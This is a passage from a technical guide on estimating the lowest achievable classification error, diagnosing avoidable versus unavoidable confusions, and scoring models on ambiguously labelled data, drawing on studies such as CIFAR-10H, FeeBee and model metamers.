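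In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that this bias never raises the estimate on average. When the votes happen to favour the less likely class, the formula counts the votes for the more likely one, because they are fewer. The bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of votes on inputs where one class is clearly more likely, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number on inputs near fifty-fifty, so datasets with mostly clear inputs need fewer annotators.

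Ishida and colleagues propose a correction for cases where the evaluator knows which class is more likely for each item. The evaluator counts the votes for the less likely class, even when that class gets more votes. For grey items, these are the "blue" votes, and their share averages 40% whether there are three voters or one.

Knowing the more likely class for every input amounts to having the best possible classifier. An evaluator who uses an ordinary classifier's answers instead gets that classifier's error rate against the votes, which on average can't be below the floor. The plain minority share is on average too low, so the floor lies between the two averages, provided that the votes are independent draws from the class probabilities.

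### When the soft labels are wrong in the same direction

That proviso is strong, because it requires people to split 60 to 40 on an item with 60 to 40 odds. If the annotators saw only the sensor readings and knew the odds, each of them would sensibly call every grey item orange, so the minority share and the estimated floor would both be zero. In other projects, annotators see a worse picture than the classifier does, or are more hesitant than the evidence warrants. Their votes then split too evenly, and the estimated floor is too high. Adding more annotators of the same kind doesn't fix either problem.

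Ushio and colleagues propose correcting distorted soft labels by calibration, which adjusts probabilities to match observed frequencies. Each item also needs one ordinary label, drawn according to the true class probabilities. Their preferred version, isotonic calibration, sorts the items by soft label and replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the ordinary labels. The evaluator then averages the smaller of each item's two class probabilities, as before. The original soft labels can be far too close to 50% or far too close to 0% or 100%, but they must rank the items correctly.

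Calibration alone doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Somebody who gave every item on the belt a 52% chance of being orange would be perfectly calibrated, since 52% of items are orange, but the estimated floor would be 48%. Grouping different inputs together can only lose information about their classes, so apart from sampling error, calibrated soft labels can overestimate the floor but not underestimate it. The ranking requirement rules out this grouping. Even then, halving the main term of the bound on the estimate's error takes eight times as many items.

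Both groups of researchers also apply calibrated scores to the International Conference on Learning Representations, where reviewers score papers and the organisers accept or reject them. Ishida and colleagues estimate a Bayes error of 6.8% for 2017, 9.6% for 2022 and 8.0% for 2023. The ordinary label here is the organisers' decision, so these figures estimate how often the best guess of that decision from the reviewers' average score would be wrong. Ushio and colleagues describe such a figure as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. That description seems too strong, because nobody recorded whether the papers were good.

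### Fitting a model of the data

The third method learns how the inputs of each class are distributed and calculates how much the learned distributions overlap. Theisen and colleagues do this with a normalizing flow, a neural network that reversibly transforms bell-shaped clouds of points into realistic images. Because the transformation is reversible, it loses no information and leaves the Bayes error unchanged. The researchers can therefore calculate the overlap of the bell-shaped clouds, since calculating the overlap of the images directly is not feasible.

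The answer is exact for the images that the flow generates. It is right for the real images only if the flow imitates them well, and Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct way of checking how far the two floors differ. The comparison with the best published models of the time is not encouraging:

| Dataset | Estimated floor | Best model's error, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
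| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.76% | 0.99% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.80% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST, merged (letters and digits) | 10.0% | 19.0% |

On six of the eleven datasets that Theisen and colleagues examined, a model had already beaten the estimated floor, and on CIFAR-10 it did so by a factor of eight. They emphasise that the estimates are about the right size and rank the datasets in roughly the right order of difficulty. The estimates may well be useful for ranking, but an evaluator who had trusted the CIFAR-10 figure would have stopped work at 2.5% error when 0.3% was possible. The flow fitted CIFAR-10 poorly, probably because there were too few training images.

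The flow is more convincing as a source of artificial test problems. Theisen and colleagues used it to generate imitation MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images for which the lowest possible error was known. They adjusted how much the classes overlapped and trained strong image classifiers on 60,000 of the images. The classifiers' error was close to the minimum when the classes overlapped little, but well above it when they overlapped a lot. So on hard tasks, even a good model's error can be far above the minimum.

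### The human labels for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of soft labels for all of these images. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because people disagree more about small, blurry pictures. They recruited 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk. After some practice, each person classified 200 images by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture in an order that varied between people. An obvious image appeared after every 20 to check attention, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. The rest made 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image.

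Ishida and colleagues used these votes to estimate an error floor for two-class versions of CIFAR-10, such as animals against artefacts. They compared the floor with the error of a Vision Transformer, a large image classifier that was among the best available. The model's error was below the estimated floor in all four versions they tried. On one version of animals against artefacts, the model's error was 0.05%, or about 5 images in 10,000, which Ushio and colleagues still used as the best known result in 2025.

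The researchers also gathered about 67 votes for each Fashion-MNIST test image, discarding answers from anyone who took less than 30 seconds over a batch of ten. After they merged the ten kinds of clothing into two groups, an average of 3.478% of an image's votes went to the less popular group. ResNet-18's prediction differed from a randomly chosen vote 3.852% of the time. By the bracketing argument above, the lowest possible error in predicting one person's vote probably lies between those figures, so ResNet-18 has little room to improve.

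Neither figure is the floor for the labels that came with Fashion-MNIST. The best model in the table above was wrong on 3.09% of images when choosing among all ten classes, and merging classes can only correct some of its errors. So a two-class floor for those labels can't be much above 3.09%, unless the model had an unfair advantage. The human votes contain disagreement that the recorded labels don't.

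### Testing the estimators on real data

On real data nobody knows the true floor, so one can't check an estimate directly. Renggli and colleagues found a partial way round this, which they call FeeBee. They replace a known share of the labels with random ones, which raises the floor by a known amount, and observe whether the estimate rises by as much. If a share ρ of labels becomes random,

new floor = old floor + ρ × (1 − 1/C − old floor)

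On the belt, randomising half the labels raises the floor from 8.8% to 29.4%. Even when the original floor is unknown, it must lie between zero and the best model's error. If that model errs on 9% of items, the new floor must lie between 25% and 29.5%, and FeeBee penalises any estimate outside that range. It repeats this at eleven noise levels and adds up the penalties. A score of 0 means no penalties, and 1 is what random guessing would get.

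The researchers tested seven estimators on three image datasets and three collections of reviews. Methods based on nearest neighbours gave the best lower bounds. On CIFAR-10, the best of them scored 0.03, where lower is better, and an estimator that modelled the density of each class scored 0.36. On SST2, a set of short film reviews, no method scored below 0.29. For upper bounds, no method was consistently best.

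These scores overstate how well the methods would work for an ordinary user, because Renggli and colleagues report each method with the settings and image features that gave it the best score. An ordinary user can't choose settings that way. When the researchers picked the settings that gave the lowest estimate on the original labels, only two methods stayed close to their best scores everywhere. One uses the single nearest neighbour. The other links all the items in a tree of shortest connections and counts the links between different classes.

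FeeBee also depends on having a strong model to compare with. On Yelp reviews, where the best model was wrong 27.8% of the time, a nearest-neighbour method got a perfect score of 0.00 although its estimates clearly failed to follow the added noise. A good score shows only that an estimator responds properly to random label noise. Two estimators can both score 0 while giving different values for the lowest possible error before noise is added, both below the best model's error.

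Ushio and colleagues used the same test to choose between ways of calibrating soft labels. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, a simpler method that fits an S-shaped curve, both did well on most datasets. The method that sorts soft labels into bins was sensitive to the number of bins. With 25 bins on Fashion-MNIST, its estimate of the lowest possible error was far above the error of an ordinary ResNet-18.

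### When a model scores better than the floor

A classifier can score below the lowest possible error rate only by luck, and the probability of that is easy to calculate. For example, a classifier with a true error rate of 8.8% would make 80 or fewer errors on a 1,000-item test about one time in five. If a classifier scores too far below the estimated minimum for luck to be a plausible explanation, something is wrong with the test or the estimate.

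The model may have seen the test items during training. Ishida and colleagues suspected this first when the Vision Transformer beat their CIFAR-10 floor, because an earlier study had found that about 3% of the test images had duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. They tested the model on a version of the test set with the duplicates replaced, and then on a separate set of new images. Its error rose slightly on the first and considerably on the second but stayed below the floor on both, so leaked images may have helped the model but didn't explain the result.

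A model can also learn the annotators' habits, which can push its measured error below the floor as well as reverse a ranking. If the clerk at the conveyor belt labels every grey item "orange" without looking, a machine that does the same will appear to have an error rate of 0.8%, a tenth of the true floor. An audit of the labels would expose this, but a new test set labelled by the same clerk would not.

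For CIFAR-10, the most likely explanation is that the estimate itself was wrong. The dataset was built by searching the internet for the name of each class, shrinking the photographs, and then having people remove the wrong ones, so its labels carry information from the search and from the full-sized pictures. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken pictures. They were less certain, which made the minority shares larger and the floor too high. Having too few annotators can't be the reason, since that makes the floor too low.

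When Ishida and colleagues scored the Vision Transformer against randomly drawn human votes instead, its error was at or slightly above the estimated floor. They conclude that the model has reached, or is about to reach, the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H. This conclusion is about predicting which label a person will choose. A classifier that always picks the most popular label would score exactly at the estimated floor on this test, even where most people are wrong about the picture.

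Before accepting that a model's error is below the floor, an evaluator should therefore check that the error and the floor refer to the same inputs and the same kind of label. For example, a floor for sensor readings alone doesn't apply to a machine that also has the ultraviolet lamp.

### Why human error is not the Bayes error

The human error rate can be higher or lower than the lowest achievable error, though people often treat the two as the same, particularly for images and speech. The CIFAR-10H annotators spent under five seconds on each image, and a model can use faint patterns in the pixels that people don't notice. In separating animals from artefacts, the Vision Transformer's 0.05% error rate suggests that the shrunken images contain nearly all the evidence needed, even though people looking at them disagree more often than that. A model that makes fewer errors than people may still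 be far above the lowest achievable error.

People can also do better than the floor if they have evidence that the classifier lacks. A worker who picks items up off the conveyor belt can sort them without error, which no machine that receives only the readings can do. A doctor who has examined a patient may know things that aren't in the scan. Comparing that doctor with a classifier that gets only the scan is a fair way to decide whom to trust with the diagnosis, but the classifier could not reach the doctor's error rate through better training. To make the human error rate comparable, the evaluator has to give people the same input as the classifier and enough time to study it, and score both against a true class established some other way.

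## Telling avoidable confusions from unavoidable ones

An error floor applies to a whole dataset, so it doesn't show whether a particular error was avoidable. For example, if a photo classifier labels a cat as a dog, an evaluator can't tell from the error floor whether a better model would have recognised the cat.

Any error is avoidable when considered alone. The sorting machine could classify every blue item with a grey reading correctly by calling all items with grey readings blue, but it would make more errors overall. Judging whether an error was avoidable therefore means checking whether the input contains any evidence that distinguishes the item from similar items of the other class.

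There are several ways to look for that evidence, listed below starting with the easier ones. If a person or a model can separate the two classes in new cases better than chance, using the same inputs, then the inputs contain that evidence and some of the errors are avoidable. If every person and model tested fails, the inputs may still contain it, so a negative result is less conclusive than a positive one.

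### Looking for duplicates

The easiest test is to search for identical inputs with different labels. The evaluator should compare inputs in the form the classifier receives, after any cropping, shrinking or rounding, because two photographs that differ at full size may match afterwards. In each group of identical inputs, as with the grey items, any fixed rule will disagree with at least as many labels as there are in the minority.

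The labels need checking before anyone calls such errors unavoidable. Two patients with different conditions may have identical medical records, so their different labels may both be correct. But identical photographs are usually copies of a single photograph, so if their labels conflict, either one label is wrong or the class definition doesn't settle the case.

Exact matches are common only when the input consists of a few coarse measurements. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, grouped 2,893 emergency patients by nine recorded characteristics and found 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Photographs of different things almost never match exactly, so the evaluator has to look for near-duplicates. These can suggest that a confusion is unavoidable but can't prove it, because two almost identical X-rays may still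 differ in one faint shadow that determines the diagnosis.

### Asking people who see only the input

The next step is to show several people the confused inputs exactly as the model receives them, without the recorded labels. If they can separate the classes, the inputs contain information the model isn't using. A better model may still be able to separate the classes even if people can't.

People are useful here even when they are less accurate than the model, because they make different mistakes. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues) compared three sets of human labels with the answers of 13 classifiers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The people were right about 82% of the time and the classifiers between 84.5% and 90%. But the people were more accurate than the classifiers on images where the classifiers had low confidence.

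Human accuracy depended only slightly on how confident the classifiers were. But when people took a long time over an image or disagreed about it, the classifiers tended to get it wrong. So human difficulty is probably a better sign of missing evidence than low classifier confidence.

### Asking people who see more

If people who see only the input can't tell the classes apart, but people with extra evidence can, such as the worker who picks items up off the belt, the input probably lacks the information needed to distinguish the classes. A new measurement might then help, but a better model would not.

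Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a statistical test for this kind of extra knowledge. They applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Hospitals can also use the Glasgow-Blatchford score for this decision, which adds up points for characteristics such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The test checks whether the doctors' decisions contain information about the patients' outcomes that the score's nine inputs don't.

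The researchers pair patients who are identical on all nine inputs and count the doctors' errors. They toss a coin for each pair and swap the two patients' admission decisions if it lands heads. Then they recount the errors, and repeat this process 1,000 times. If the doctors know nothing relevant beyond the nine inputs, swapping should not change the number of errors on average. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled ones, the doctors must be using other information.

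The study covered 3,617 patients, and one run used 1,000 identical pairs. A swap can change the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. Patients counted as needing care if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. In 42 of the 44 such pairs, the doctors had admitted the right patient, and coin tosses would do at least that well less than once in ten billion attempts.

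Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown this. The doctors admitted 86% of patients although only about 42% needed it, so 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been correct for 79% of patients, but it would have meant sending home about 27% of those who needed care, whereas the doctors sent home about 1%.

One objection is that admission can affect the outcome. A patient may receive urgent treatment in hospital that they would not have received at home, which would make the decision to admit look right. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decides on that treatment, and that the records show which discharged patients came back. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

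It is also unclear what the doctors knew. They may have asked about blood thinners, which the score ignores, or used the exact haemoglobin level, which the score rounds to a six-point scale. Results were similar with other definitions of the inputs. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, so the test shows that the doctors knew something extra but not how many errors that knowledge could prevent. The test also needs closely matched pairs, which makes it unsuitable for images.

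### Inputs that a set of models cannot tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, avoid the need for matched pairs by grouping inputs that "look the same" to a chosen set of models. They call a group S algorithmically indistinguishable if, for every model f in the set,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Here X is the input, Y is the outcome, f(X) is the model's prediction and α is a small tolerance. The covariance, Cov, measures whether predictions and outcomes rise and fall together. Within such a group, none of the models' predictions are much help in telling who has which outcome.

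The definition depends on the set of models. If the set contained every possible rule and α were zero, every input in the group would have the same class probability, as grey readings do. With a smaller set, the group may include inputs that a better model could separate.

To use the definition, an evaluator chooses the models, divides the inputs into groups that satisfy it, and checks whether an expert's answers correlate with the outcomes within each group. Where they do, the evaluator predicts the outcome from the expert's answer. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that this prediction has a lower mean squared error than any of the chosen models, by at least four times the squared covariance between answer and outcome, minus 2α. For example, if orange counts as 1 and blue as 0, and a worker names the colour of every grey item correctly, the covariance is 0.24 and the guaranteed improvement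 is 0.23. The actual improvement is 0.24, because the error falls from 0.24 to zero.

They tried the method on 500 chest X-rays and eight models from a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. All eight models classified 148 of the patients as positive. The published rates imply that 106 of these had the condition and 42 did not. Three radiologists who saw only the X-rays correctly classified 18, 20 and 8 of the 42 as negative, which suggests that the images contained evidence not reflected in the models' answers.

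The radiologists also missed 17, 29 and 7 of the 106 patients who had the condition. In total, they made 41, 51 and 41 errors, compared with 42 for each model. Their answers contained extra information, but replacing the models' answers with theirs would hardly have reduced errors.

Even the extra information warrants caution, for two reasons. The "true" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so the three radiologists may partly have reproduced their colleagues' habits. The comparison also used the models' yes-or-no answers, although their underlying scores might have separated some of the 148 patients.

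The emergency-room data gave a similar result. In their 2024 follow-up, Alur and colleagues divided patients into seven groups that no small decision tree could usefully split further. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions were still correlated with outcomes. But on 724 new patients, adding those decisions to the prediction reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts can therefore have information that is missing from a model's predictions without improving those predictions much on average. When to pass a case to an expert is a separate decision, covered in "Deciding what to do with inputs the classifier cannot tell apart".

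### Trying another model

A stronger model can also show that a confusion is avoidable, but only if it separates the classes better than the first model on new examples from the whole group of confused inputs. Correcting the first model's errors is not enough, since a machine that called every grey item blue would do that too.

If the second model also fails, that is weak evidence that the confusion is unavoidable, because models tend to fail on the same inputs. Liu and colleagues found that their 13 classifiers made similar mistakes, even when they were trained on different people's labels or had different network designs. Ten failures by similar models may therefore be little more evidence than one. Shared failures can also indicate a bad label, as Guo found with the ImageNet photographs that every classifier in his main group got wrong. It makes sense to choose a second model that differs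 as much as possible from the first, for example in both training data and design.

Another test is to retrain the same model on more examples. If its errors on the confused group keep falling, the model had not yet learned all it could from those inputs.

### Comparing the two inputs inside the model

A neural network processes an input in stages, and each stage produces a list of numbers called activations. An evaluator with access to the network can feed in two inputs that it confuses and compare their activations at each stage. If the inputs differ but their activations match at some stage, the network has discarded the difference by then. Later stages can't recover it if information flows only forwards, as Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) note in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

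Real activations rarely match exactly, so the evaluator needs a standard for how similar is similar enough. Feather and colleagues use the similarity between randomly chosen pairs of examples as a baseline, and count two activations as a match only if they are far more similar than that.

This comparison shows where a difference disappears but not whether the difference matters. Two photographs of the same cat differ in thousands of pixels, and a good classifier should ignore most of that. To find out whether useful evidence is disappearing, the evaluator can train a simple classifier on the activations from each stage. If the simple classifier separates the two classes at an early stage but not at a late one, the network has probably lost useful evidence.

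### How much models discard

Feather and colleagues measured this loss by making model metamers, which are inputs that differ from one another but produce nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network. They recorded a network's activations for a natural image, then adjusted random noise step by step until its activations matched. They kept only results that the network also assigned to the same class as the original image.

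They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories such as "dog" or "chair". For all ten standard image networks in the main experiments, people recognised metamers from the early stages, but their accuracy fell for later stages and was close to chance for the last ones. Many of the late-stage images looked like noise, although the network responded to them as it did to the original photographs. Networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results.

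People might have private metamers of their own, but nobody can check, because making metamers requires access to the system's internal activity. Feather and colleagues argue that a recognition system needn't have blind spots this large, because changes to a network's design or training made its metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, helped considerably, but late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images.

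Other networks also tended to fail to recognise metamers generated from a network's late stages. This is a reason to try a different model, since one network may keep a difference that another discards. It is less clear how many ordinary errors these losses cause. The recognisability of a network's metamers did not correlate significantly with its accuracy on unusual images such as line drawings and silhouettes.

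Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate how large a set of images a network accepts as one class. They define the set as every image to which the network gives a probability above 90% for that class. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the probability passes 90%. They then measure how many independent directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

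d = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Each λ is the variance in one direction. d is 3 if the samples vary equally in three directions and in no others, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one direction. The researchers also used a second measure, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours. This measure tends to be too low when there are few samples.

For natural CIFAR-10 images of one class, the participation ratio was about 10, out of a possible 3,072, and the second measure was about 20. For the images that a standard network accepted, the figures were about 3,060 and at least 500. Even for the most attack-resistant networks, they were about 250 and 150.

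The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers sampled the network's set from noise, while the human figures come from photographs already in the dataset. People would also recognise a cat in a drawing, in strange colours or under faint static, which can vary in all 3,072 directions. A test in which people judged images generated in the same way as the network's would be fairer and would probably show a smaller gap.

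There is stronger evidence that networks confidently accept images that people would reject. Nearly all the samples looked like noise, and only a few from the most attack-resistant networks were recognisable. Attackers can exploit the differences that networks discard (see "Checking whether an attack has changed the true class").

### Can a model's own uncertainty separate the causes?

These tests take work, so it would be easier to tell from a model's output whether an error was avoidable. Researchers have tried to do this by estimating epistemic uncertainty (from a lack of training) separately from aleatoric uncertainty (from the data).

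A common method is to train several copies of a model from different random starting points. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses ten. The method measures uncertainty as entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (fifty-fifty):

- total uncertainty = entropy of the copies' average prediction
- aleatoric uncertainty = average entropy of the copies' separate predictions
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

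If ten sorting machines all give a grey item a 60% chance of being orange, the total uncertainty is 0.97 bits, and all of it counts as aleatoric. If five give it a 99% chance and five give it a 1% chance, the average is 50% and the total is 1 bit. Each machine's prediction is nearly certain, so only 0.08 bits count as aleatoric and the other 0.92 count as epistemic.

*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) describes an alternative that uses an input's nearest neighbours. Conflicting labels among the neighbours suggest aleatoric uncertainty, and a long distance to all of them suggests epistemic uncertainty. This method has the same weakness as a search for near-duplicates, because the neighbours may differ in the detail that distinguishes the classes.

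The method with several copies fails when all the copies share a fault. If the same software discards part of the sensor's reading before it reaches any of the ten machines, all ten might output 60%, and the method would attribute the uncertainty to the data even if better software could remove it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show in *Position* that unaccounted bias raises the aleatoric estimate and lowers the epistemic one in this way. An evaluator who relied on these estimates would mistake some avoidable errors for unavoidable ones.

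Such methods are hard to test on real data because, as *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out, existing datasets don't give the true aleatoric uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by taking real inputs from 13 datasets and generating the outcomes themselves. They tested 17 methods, and most missed the model's bias. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, a way of describing which functions could plausibly fit the data, came closest to the true values. The models predicted numbers rather than classes, so the ranking may not apply to classifiers.

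Other researchers use indirect tests, with conflicting results. Another paper also called *Position* (2025), on language-model agents, reports that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, although unfamiliarity should be epistemic. It also reports that epistemic estimates predict annotator noise about as well as aleatoric ones. The paper concludes that nobody can separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty exactly.

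*HybridFlow* (2025) reports a low correlation between its epistemic and aleatoric estimates as evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated, but estimates can be uncorrelated even if neither measures what it should. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) offers better evidence. Its epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors, while its aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions and tracked disagreement between people. The aleatoric estimate tracked this disagreement only on datasets whose labels recorded it, which required labels from several annotators.

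Language models also face ambiguous questions, such as "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't specify the championship. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as aleatoric uncertainty, since even a perfect model couldn't resolve it. A model can assume one sport and give the same answer on every attempt, so variation between its answers won't always reveal the ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that ambiguous questions received lower uncertainty scores than questions that models answered wrongly. For some models, asking them to state their confidence detected the ambiguity better.

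*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates ambiguity from the possible meanings of a question instead of from the answers. This detected ambiguity better, but on average it still rated a random ambiguous question as more ambiguous than a random clear one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps predict errors, but its models need training questions already labeled for ambiguity.

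For now, a model's uncertainty is more useful for choosing which inputs to investigate than for deciding whether an error was avoidable. The table lists the likely causes of a confusion and the signs of each that the other tests can reveal. More than one cause may apply.

### From cause to remedy

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recorded label | Informed people agree on a different class | Correct the label and score again |
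| Evidence missing from the input | People who see more can separate the classes, but people and models that receive only the input can't | Add a measurement, or use someone who has the evidence |
| Unsettled class definition | Informed people still disagree after seeing everything relevant | Clarify the definition, or accept more than one label |
| Too little training | Retrained copies disagree, and errors fall as examples are added | Collect more examples of the confused classes |
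| Model discards a useful difference | People or another model can separate the same inputs, or the classes separate at an early stage of the network but not a late one | Change the model, its training or the software that prepares its inputs |
| Unknown | No person, model or available measurement separates the classes | Treat the confusion as unavoidable for now, and record which tests failed |

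## Scoring inputs that have no single right label

Even with corrected labels and all the available evidence, well-informed people will disagree about some inputs. Evaluators still have to score these inputs, and the scoring rule can determine which of two models scores higher. The right rule depends on what people disagree about.

### Hidden facts and open definitions

Suppose two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole in a photograph is a melanoma, and nobody has taken a biopsy. The mole either is a melanoma or isn't, so one of them is wrong even if nobody ever learns which. Now suppose two people disagree about whether a remark is offensive. They may know the same facts about the speaker and the audience and still disagree without either being mistaken, because the word "offensive" leaves open whose reaction counts.

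Su assumes that every input has one correct label, so if two labels conflict, at least one must be wrong. Su traces the usual way of estimating these hidden correct labels to Dawid and Skene's 1979 work on clinicians who disagreed about patients. The method starts with a guess at the correct labels and uses it to estimate how often each clinician errs. It then uses those error rates to weight the clinicians' votes, which gives a better guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Researchers later used this method on radar images of Venus where scientists had marked possible volcanoes. Nobody could check the marks on site, but each one either was a volcano or wasn't, so it made sense to test one scientist against labels estimated from all the others.

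The same calculation would also produce a "correct" label for every potentially offensive remark. But it would treat people who often disagree with the majority as error-prone, which assumes that each remark has a right label. An evaluator can sometimes avoid this assumption by asking a narrower question, such as "Would most adult users of this site call the remark offensive?" That question has a true answer, and a large enough survey could find it.

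Medical labels are often uncertain both because some facts are hidden and because the definitions of the categories leave some cases open. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, produces only moderate agreement in dermatology, even though doctors treat it as definitive. Some of that disagreement is presumably error. But *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses bone marrow cells that lie on the border between two categories, where a majority vote gives a borderline case a definite label. A model that agrees with 94% of such labels is therefore not necessarily right about 94% of patients.

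### One item under four scoring rules

Suppose ten people look at a photograph of an item from the conveyor belt, and six call it orange and four call it blue. One machine assigns orange a probability of 100%, while a second assigns 60% to orange and 40% to blue. Where a scoring rule uses probabilities, the penalty below is the sum over both classes of the squared difference between the machine's probability and the target.

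| Scoring rule | "Orange" with certainty | 60/40 | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label, top answer only | correct | correct | tie |
| Majority label, squared penalty | 0 | 0.32 | the certain machine |
| Any acceptable label | correct | correct | tie |
| Distance from the annotators' shares | 0.32 | 0 | the 60/40 machine |
| Leave the item out | no score | no score | other items decide |

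Both penalties are 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 because swapping the target and the answer doesn't change the sum. A third machine that answered "blue" with certainty would be wrong under the majority rule and correct under the "any acceptable label" rule. Its distance from the annotators' shares would be 0.72.

The choice of distance measure also affects the score. Many researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a logarithmic measure whose value depends on which distribution comes first. In one direction, the certain machine's penalty is infinite, because it gave zero probability to a label that four people chose. In the other, the penalty is only 0.74 bits. A single item like this can therefore make a model's average penalty infinite in one direction and barely change it in the other.

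An evaluator who has only one label per item can still reward the 60/40 answer. When each item is scored against one randomly chosen annotator, the certain machine's squared penalty averages 0.80 and the 60/40 machine's averages 0.48. The gap is again 0.32, but measuring it reliably takes many items. Scoring only the top answers would hide the gap, because both machines' top answers match a random annotator 60% of the time.

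### When each rule is right

Scoring against the majority label suits a system that must take one action per item, if the majority view is the policy or the best available guess at a hidden fact. If a website hides comments that most raters find toxic, its classifier only needs to predict the majority's judgment. Majority labels are a poor test of predicted probabilities, however. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* warns that scoring this way favours models that match the simplified labels over models whose probabilities reflect realistic uncertainty.

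When somebody will use the model's probabilities, for instance to decide which comments need a moderator, the better score is their distance from the share of annotators who chose each label. If the question is what a particular group of people thinks, the model should predict that group's shares. If the label depends on a fact the annotators can't observe, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous, their shares only estimate the probability of each class, and the annotators may all be biased in the same direction. A later biopsy result is then a better target than dermatologists' votes, and the evaluator can score the model's probabilities against it.

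This rule also needs plenty of annotators. If the population splits 60/40, a random group of ten will split exactly six to four only about a quarter of the time. A machine that matched the population perfectly would still average a penalty of 0.048 against groups of ten. Every machine's average penalty rises by that amount, so the ranking is unaffected on average, but a penalty above zero doesn't prove that a machine is wrong.

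Accepting any defensible label makes sense when several labels are true, as with a photograph of a dog carrying a ball. It would be dangerous for a mole that dermatologists disagree about, because a model would get full marks for answering "harmless" if any dermatologist had said the same. On a two-class task where both labels are defensible, every answer gets full marks.

Evaluators can reasonably exclude an item if it is unusable, or if their published claim covers only clear cases and they report what share of cases are clear. Excluding items can make a test harder or easier. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all considered clear enough to grade. It could score only 78, because it had to reconstruct each dermatologist's separate diagnoses from the public files.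 Compared with the 240 excluded cases, those 78 had more diagnoses each, and the dermatologists were less confident about them.

No rule can make accuracy informative on items where people are evenly split. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. On a 60/40 item, an expert who always gives the more popular answer agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time, while someone flipping a coin agrees 50% of the time. On a 50/50 item, the expert also agrees with the annotator only 50% of the time.

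### ImageNet with several valid labels

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many show several objects. Its annotators saw the name of a class above a grid of photographs and picked the ones that matched. Gala cites a 2020 finding that people give significantly different answers when they choose the right class for a single photograph. An annotator can pick a picture of a cluttered desk as a match for "desk" even if most people would have named the monitor.

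Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation photographs in *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020). Models proposed classes for each photograph and people judged which of them applied, so a photograph could have several labels. A model's top answer counted as correct if it matched any of them. On the new labels, recent models had improved much less over older ones than the original labels suggested. Part of the apparent progress probably came from models learning patterns specific to the original labelling.

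The "any acceptable label" rule works well here because a photograph can contain both a desk and a monitor, and a model is unlikely to guess an acceptable label by luck among 1,000 classes. But it gives a model the same credit for naming a small object in the corner as for naming the main subject. A user who needs every object listed would have to compare the model's whole list with the annotators' list.

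### Skin conditions ranked by dermatologists

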